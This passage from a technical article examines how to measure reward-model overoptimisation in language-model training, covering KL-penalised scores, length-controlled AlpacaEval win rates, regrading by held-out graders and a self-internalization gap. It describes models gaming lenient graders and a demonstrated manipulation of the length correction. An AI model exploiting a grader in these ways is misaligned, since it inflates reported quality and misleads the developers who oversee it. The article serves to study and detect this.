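In a score–KL curve, each point is a training checkpoint, a value of n in best-of-n, or a finished training run. Gao and colleagues plotted scores from both the small training grader and the large reference grader, so readers could see where the two separated. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient and plotted each finished model's reward-model score on held-out prompts. Its new algorithm and the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO had very similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plotted GPT-4's win rates for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those curves too.

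To compare methods at equal KL, a reader looks at their curves at the same point on the horizontal axis. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, add the highest average grade that any method could reach at each KL. They prove that the KL-penalised optimum π* has an average grade above the base model's by exactly

β · [D(π*‖π₀) + D(π₀‖π*)]

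In the earlier example, 1% of answers are worthless but get full marks, and the rest get 0.6. At β = 0.1, the two divergences are 0.99 and 0.39 nats, so the average grade rises by 0.1 × (0.99 + 0.39) ≈ 0.14.

They also write the gain as a covariance over the base model's answers. If W is any score for an answer, optimising the grade U changes the average of W by

Cov(W, exp(U/β)/Z)

A developer can therefore estimate the whole curve before training by grading samples from the base model. The estimates typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though small values of β required more samples. Reweighting n samples cannot produce a divergence above ln n, so the 10,000 samples per prompt that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for the final curve can only cover divergences up to 9.2 nats.

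In tests on summarisation and on safe answers to harmful prompts, best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL. PPO, GRPO and DPO (which trains directly on preference data) were well below it, even after extensive tuning. But the scores came from the reward model that best-of-n, PPO and GRPO had optimised, so the comparison measures how efficiently each method raises the grade, not how much of that rise is a real improvement in quality. In the example above, the optimised model is exactly on the limit, yet its true quality falls by 0.21 while its grade rises by 0.14.

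Gao and colleagues found two further problems with equal-KL comparisons. At a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the training grader's score but did not measurably improve the reference grader's, so a comparison based on the training grader would have shown a false gain from the penalty. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n but reached a higher peak on the reference grader. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise.

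The covariance formula partly solves this problem, because W can be a better measure of quality than the grade. If people or a stronger grader score the same base-model samples, the formula estimates how much true quality would change at each β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using this method to choose between reward models without training a model against each one. As with HedgeTune, labels matter most for the answers with the highest grades.

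### A penalised score and its price

Suppose models A and B come from the same base model. A scores 70% at a distance of 2 nats from the base model, and B scores 74% at 20 nats. B scores four points higher but is 18 nats farther away, so B leads if β is below 4/18, or about 0.22 points per nat, and A leads if β is above that.

| β (points per nat) | Penalised score of A | Penalised score of B |
|---|---|---|
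| 0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.1 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| 0.22 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| 0.5 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 68.0 | 54.0 |

Developers use different coefficients in training, and whether A or B ranks higher depends on which one is applied. For scores between 0 and 1, DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to 0.1 points per nat and puts B ahead. Scale AI's rubric experiment used 0.01, or 1 point per nat, which puts A ahead by 14 points. Developers pick these values to make training work, and algorithms such as GRPO rescale the grades first, so neither value is a natural choice for a benchmark.

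Subtracting a fixed amount per nat of distance from the base model can't correctly remove the false part of a gain at every distance, even in the simplest case. In the earlier example with independent normal quality and error, the false half of the gain is 1.41 at 2 nats, or 0.71 per nat. At 8 nats it is 2.83, or 0.35 per nat. A deduction per nat that is right at 2 nats would therefore remove twice the false part at 8.

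A penalised score does have one rigorous interpretation. The inequality that limits the average grade at a given divergence also applies to the average grading error. For any positive β, therefore,

true quality ≥ score − β · D − β · ln E₀[exp(X/β)]

where E₀ is the average over the base model's answers. The last term is the same for all models with that base model, so ranking them by penalised score ranks them by a guaranteed minimum of true quality.

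The guarantee is weak at values of β that let B compete with A. Suppose that 1% of the base model's answers are worthless but get full marks, and that the grader is exact on the rest. The best guarantee for A comes from a β of about 20 points per nat, roughly 90 times the break-even value. At that β, the deductions are 41 points for divergence and 17 for the last term, which leaves a guaranteed quality of only 12%. No β gives B a guarantee above zero.

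### What distance adds and where it misleads

Suppose the base model scores 60%. Checkpoint A scores 70% at a KL divergence of 2 nats from the base model, and checkpoint B, from later in the same training run, scores 74% at 20 nats. The first 2 nats raised the score by ten points, and the next 18 raised it by four. B's score alone would not show this slowdown. Evaluators who know about it can have people label answers from both checkpoints to find out whether the answers really improved between A and B.

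Even with a perfect grader and normally distributed quality, the gain grows only with the square root of KL, so each additional nat adds less. A slowdown alone is therefore not evidence of grading error. Aouad and colleagues offer a rough guide for reward models: the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons used to train the grader. If B's grader resembled the one in the earlier example, where the limit on true gain stops rising at 6.4 nats, any gain beyond that distance would need other evidence to support it.

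KL can also help predict forgetting, a problem unrelated to grading. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes research in which the divergence measured on a new task predicted how much a model forgot about earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. This is a reason to publish KL even when the grader is perfect, although the research used D(π₀‖π), the opposite direction from the usual penalty.

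The main objection to penalising KL is that it measures how far a model has moved from its base model, not whether the move was an improvement. A model that learns to give correct answers also moves away from its base model, and the penalty lowers its score for doing so. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL without affecting either grader's score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL. In practice, the summarisation models wrote equally good summaries at 9 and 114 nats. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, tabulates KL at the end of training and treats lower values as a sign of less reward hacking, but that conclusion needs separate evidence about the images.

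A small KL doesn't rule out a serious problem either. Model A's 2 nats would be enough to raise the share of worthless answers from 1% to 58%, if training changed nothing else about the distribution of answers.

Answer length also complicates comparisons, because the KL of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. If training shifts each token by 0.01 nats on average, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 2 nats and a 2,000-token answer has a divergence of 20. So A and B could have changed equally per token, with B writing answers ten times as long. Dividing by length removes this effect but can hide a decisive change. For example, a trained model might always give a particular wrong dose that the base model gave 1% of the time. If the dose is one token in a 1,000-token answer, this change adds 4.6 nats to the answer's divergence but only 0.0046 nats to the per-token average.

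To estimate KL, an evaluator samples answers from the trained model and compares the log-probabilities that the trained model and the base model assign to them. This requires output probabilities from both models. Comparing two models this way also requires that they share a base model, which models from different companies usually don't. These requirements rule out most of the comparisons on public leaderboards.

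Rare answers make the estimate unreliable even with full access. If a model gives one answer in 1,000 that its base model would give once in 10⁵⁸² attempts, that answer adds about 1.3 nats to the KL. A test of 300 answers would miss it 74% of the time. Similarly, *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) finds that rare events prevent evaluators from using samples to estimate a model's KL divergence from the true data distribution.

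*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares 1,018 open models without needing a shared base model, using the probabilities each model assigns to the same 10,000 texts. For two models that approximate the distribution of those texts well, the KL divergence is roughly half the variance of the difference between their log-likelihoods. Dividing by text length in bytes allows comparisons between models that split text into different tokens. But the texts came from a public collection, not from answers to benchmark questions, and the researchers clipped the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods, so a model's rare bad answers would be unlikely to affect the result.

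KL is easiest to report when every competitor starts from the same open models. In *PostTrainBench*, as described by Epoch AI, AI agents have ten hours and one GPU to improve base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Evaluators could measure how far each resulting model diverges from its base, but the leaderboard shows an average score. Developers of large models have become less likely to track KL during training. According to Lambert, the recipe for GLM-5 drops the penalty for divergence from a reference model, and recent Kimi models use no reference model.

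### Length-controlled win rates

If evaluators suspect a particular bias, they can correct for it directly. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for the grader's preference for long answers on AlpacaEval, which compares each model with a baseline on 805 prompts. They fit a regression in which the log-odds that the grader prefers model m to baseline b on prompt x are

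(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

The θ terms represent each model's general strength. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The last term adjusts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

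The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning with the length term set to zero. Suppose the length term's coefficient φ is 1, the other terms are zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of winning is then 68% with the length term and 50% without it.

The correction greatly reduced the effect on win rate of asking for longer or shorter answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement was only moderate (p = 0.07).

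This method needs neither output probabilities nor a base model, so it works for any company's model. It can detect systematic errors linked to length or to another feature that has been measured and added to the regression, but it doesn't show whether the extra text in a long answer is useful, padded or false.

The correction can also be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% before length control to 25.9% after it. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. The null model, which gives a constant answer, also scored higher after length control than before. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the target length in ordinary instructions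 raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

The formula also leaves length bias in the score if training makes every answer longer by a similar amount. The regression estimates φ for each model from how its results vary with length across prompts. A similar increase in every answer makes the length term almost constant, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's general strength. The penalty on φ then favours attributing the effect to strength.

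Correcting for length during training does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the correction changed the curve of win rate against KL, but win rates still fell at high KL, and overoptimisation may have become worse.

### Regrading by graders not used in training

Evaluators can also check a reported gain with a held-out grader, one not used in training, as the training experiments did. This can catch errors that nobody has named in advance. If the training grader and the held-out grader both mark the same answers from the old and new models, any change in true quality affects both gains equally. The difference between the gains is therefore

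(change in average X₁) − (change in average X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the errors of the training grader and the held-out grader. Errors that both graders share cancel in the subtraction and go unnoticed.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 regraded the results of prompt optimisation on 12 held-out tasks. Its grades showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original graders, which came from a different model family. Favouritism by the original graders therefore does not explain the gain. But there were only 12 tasks, and the human check on the graders covered only 48 items, labelled by one author.

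*Autorubric* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as the grader for training and evaluation, then checked the result with GPT-5.4-mini. The gain was smaller with the second grader but in the same direction. GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, so the difference could come from the answers as well as the grader. Regrading the original answers would have removed this ambiguity.

The choice of held-out grader can affect the conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories against graders of various sizes, then rated the stories with a separate 32-billion-parameter reference grader. One model's Elo rating from the reference grader rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. In seven of eight matched settings, models trained against graders that answered directly wrote higher-rated stories than models trained against graders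 that reasoned first, even though the reasoning graders were more accurate on a fixed test. But the reference grader had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out votes, and the smaller graders had been trained on its labels. A limited follow-up with a different grader was inconclusive overall. Raychev and colleagues also plot results against KL divergence but caution that the plots do not establish a reliable KL budget.

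Held-out graders can also become unavailable. *QUBRIC* used Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluation grader for its main results, but Anthropic retired the model after the main experiments, and later tests used Sonnet 4.6. If developers publish the answers as well as the scores, others can regrade them with newer models or human experts.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal that uses KL divergence but needs neither a second grader nor the base model. It compares how a model answers with and without the rubric:

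1. Put the rubric in the model's system prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the same model assigns to each answer, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
3. Subtract the value with the rubric from the value without it, and average over all answers.

The result, the self-internalization gap, is normally negative. Its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the model's answers with and without the rubric. A value closer to zero means the model has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric.

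This distance is more informative than distance from the base model because it is measured from a good target. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reference panel scored answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, but never scored answers written without it above 0.38.

Across the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that rise during training will correlate, so the timing of their peaks is stronger evidence. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the gap and the panel's score both peaked in the middle of training, while GPT-4o-mini's own score did not. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other.

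The signal also worked when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger models. The gap and the panel score peaked at the same step for the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the gap peaked 75 steps early for the 32-billion-parameter model. Stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the training grader's peak. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

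The gap can therefore show when a model stops learning to meet a rubric's criteria and starts exploiting a lenient grader. It can't reveal flaws in the rubric itself, because the rubric defines the target. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel usually preferred the base model's answers when it graded without the rubric. Computing the gap also requires the model's output probabilities, and there is no known way to convert the gap into benchmark points. It can help a developer choose a checkpoint, but readers can't use it to work out how much of a published gain is real.
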